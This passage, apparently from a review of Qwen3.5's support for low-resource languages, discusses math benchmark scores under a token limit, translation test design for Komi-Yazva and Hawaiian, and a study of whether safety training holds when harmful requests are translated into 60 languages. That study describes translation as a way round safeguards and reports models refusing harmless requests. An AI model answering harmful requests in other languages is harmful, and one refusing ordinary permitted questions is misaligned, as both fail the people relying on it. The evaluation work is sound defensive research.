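Alibaba reports 57.3 for the 9B model on the original PolyMATH. The two tests cover different languages, but that cannot explain a score of 4.2 in major ones. The main cause is probably that the researchers limited reasoning and answer together to 2,000 tokens, while Qwen3.5 usually reasons at much greater length. The 35B model's output averaged 1,880 tokens in the major languages and 1,919 in the others, so many answers must have been cut off.

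A test run with an older model shows the effect. In English, Qwen3-235B solved 92.8% of the easiest problems, 3.2% at the second level and none at the two hardest. Its weighted score was

(92.8 + 2 × 3.2 + 4 × 0 + 8 × 0) / 15 = 6.6

A model that solves 60% of the easiest problems and nothing else scores 4.0. Qwen3.5 failed to solve most of the problems in every language, so its scores had little room to differ. The small gaps between the two columns therefore don't prove that it is almost as good in Chuvash as in English.

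The limit may also be stricter for some languages, since Qwen3's tokenizer splits the problems in Hindi, Odia and Amharic into many more tokens than those in English.

#### The hardest languages

Across all 27 models, Odia, Amharic and Chuvash are the hardest languages even at the easiest level. On the weighted score, Greek and Polish average 0.7 points below the major languages, while Amharic and Chuvash average 4.9 points below. Odia, a language of eastern India with about 35 million speakers, was already on the Qwen3 list.

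The Amharic result is a useful check on MultiBLiMP. Models that get more than 90% of the Amharic sentence pairs right can still do poorly on school problems in Amharic.

Small models' scores vary widely between languages, while those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 vary much less. Larger models can therefore overcome much of the difficulty, but PluraMath cannot show whether this applies to the Qwen3.5 models. The 35B model scored no better than the 9B model, probably because the length limit lowered both scores. Running the same problems with a limit of 20,000 or 30,000 tokens would test this better.

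### Hawaiian and Fijian

The evidence is weakest for Hawaiian and Fijian, the two languages that Alibaba singled out. Global PIQA covers Hawaiian and M-GATE covers Fijian, but neither test requires a model to write in those languages.

Mukherjee and colleagues came closest to testing writing. They had Qwen3.5 write one sentence in each language it claimed to support, but checked only which language the sentence was in.

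Translation into Fijian would be easy to measure, because Flores-200 includes professionally translated Fijian sentences and Qwen3.5's weights are public. Hawaiian is not in Flores-200, so someone would have to collect test sentences first. Speakers would have to read and rate open-ended writing in either language.

### Building a test from 457 sentences

A small collection of sentences can be enough for a usable translation test. In *A Komi-Yazva-Russian Parallel Corpus and Evaluation Protocol*, Parshakov (2026) built one for Komi-Yazva, an endangered relative of Komi-Zyrian in Russia's Perm region, using 457 sentences with Russian translations from 74 stories in a 1961 book about the dialect. He tested older Qwen models, not Qwen3.5, but his method would suit Hawaiian well.

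Models translate each sentence three times, with zero, four and eight examples. The examples are the sentences most similar to the one being translated, measured by the short sequences of letters they share. Matching these sequences works better here than matching whole words because the same word may appear with a different ending or spelling.

The examples must come from other stories. If a story contains "The old man went to the river" and "The old man came back from the river", a model that sees the translation of the first sentence can copy most of it when translating the second. Parshakov therefore divides the stories into five groups and takes examples only from groups that are not being tested.

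A program then rejects answers that repeat the original, contain explanations or are not in Russian, so a model gets no credit for text that can't be used as a translation. Parshakov scores the remaining answers with several metrics, because one may measure similarity in wording while another counts the edits needed to correct a sentence.

The stories vary greatly in length. One has 75 sentences, or 16% of the collection, so an unusually easy or difficult story could change the result. To estimate the uncertainty, Parshakov repeatedly draws a random set of whole stories and recalculates the scores. Drawing individual sentences would make the result look more certain than it is, because sentences from the same story resemble each other.

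Parshakov's models translate only into Russian, so his test measures how well they understand Komi-Yazva but not how well they write it. For Hawaiian, researchers should also test translation into the language.

### Does safety training hold in other languages?

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests mostly with English examples, so a model might refuse a request in English but answer it in a smaller language. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested this in *How I Aligned Your Model* in 60 languages, including some with little written material.

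The researchers first replaced the dangerous words in an English request with labelled gaps, translated the rest and filled the gaps in the new language. Some versions used general terms and others used local organisations, places or events. They also filled the same gaps with harmless words, to see whether a model refuses ordinary questions that resemble dangerous ones.

The table gives results for two sets of requests, one based on the public test HarmBench and the other on a collection called WildGuardMix, whose requests are more elaborate attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The figures for Qwen3.5-27B are percentages:

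| Result | HarmBench, 60 languages | WildGuardMix, 44 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to the English originals | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Unsafe answers to translated requests | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Unsafe answers to requests with local details | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 3.5 | 17.0 |

Qwen3.5's safety training therefore seems to carry over well. Safety training does not always do so. On HarmBench, the open model Olmo 3.1 32B gave unsafe answers to none of the English requests but to 13.7% of the translated ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was about as safe as Qwen3.5 but refused 31.8% of the harmless requests.

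The 17% figure probably overstates how often Qwen3.5 refuses without good reason. When safety experts who spoke 11 of the languages reviewed a sample, they agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, so some of the refused requests may have been risky.

The average of 0.4% could also come from a single language in which the model gave unsafe answers to 24% of the requests.

A model can also score well on safety tests because it understands a language poorly. Suppose it misunderstands a dangerous request in Wolof and replies with a few meaningless sentences. The reply is not unsafe, so the model passes. If it answers a harmless request in the same way, the reply does not count as a refusal, so the model also does very well on tests for unnecessary refusals, although it would be useless to a Wolof speaker. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure how helpful the answers to harmless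 requests are in each language.
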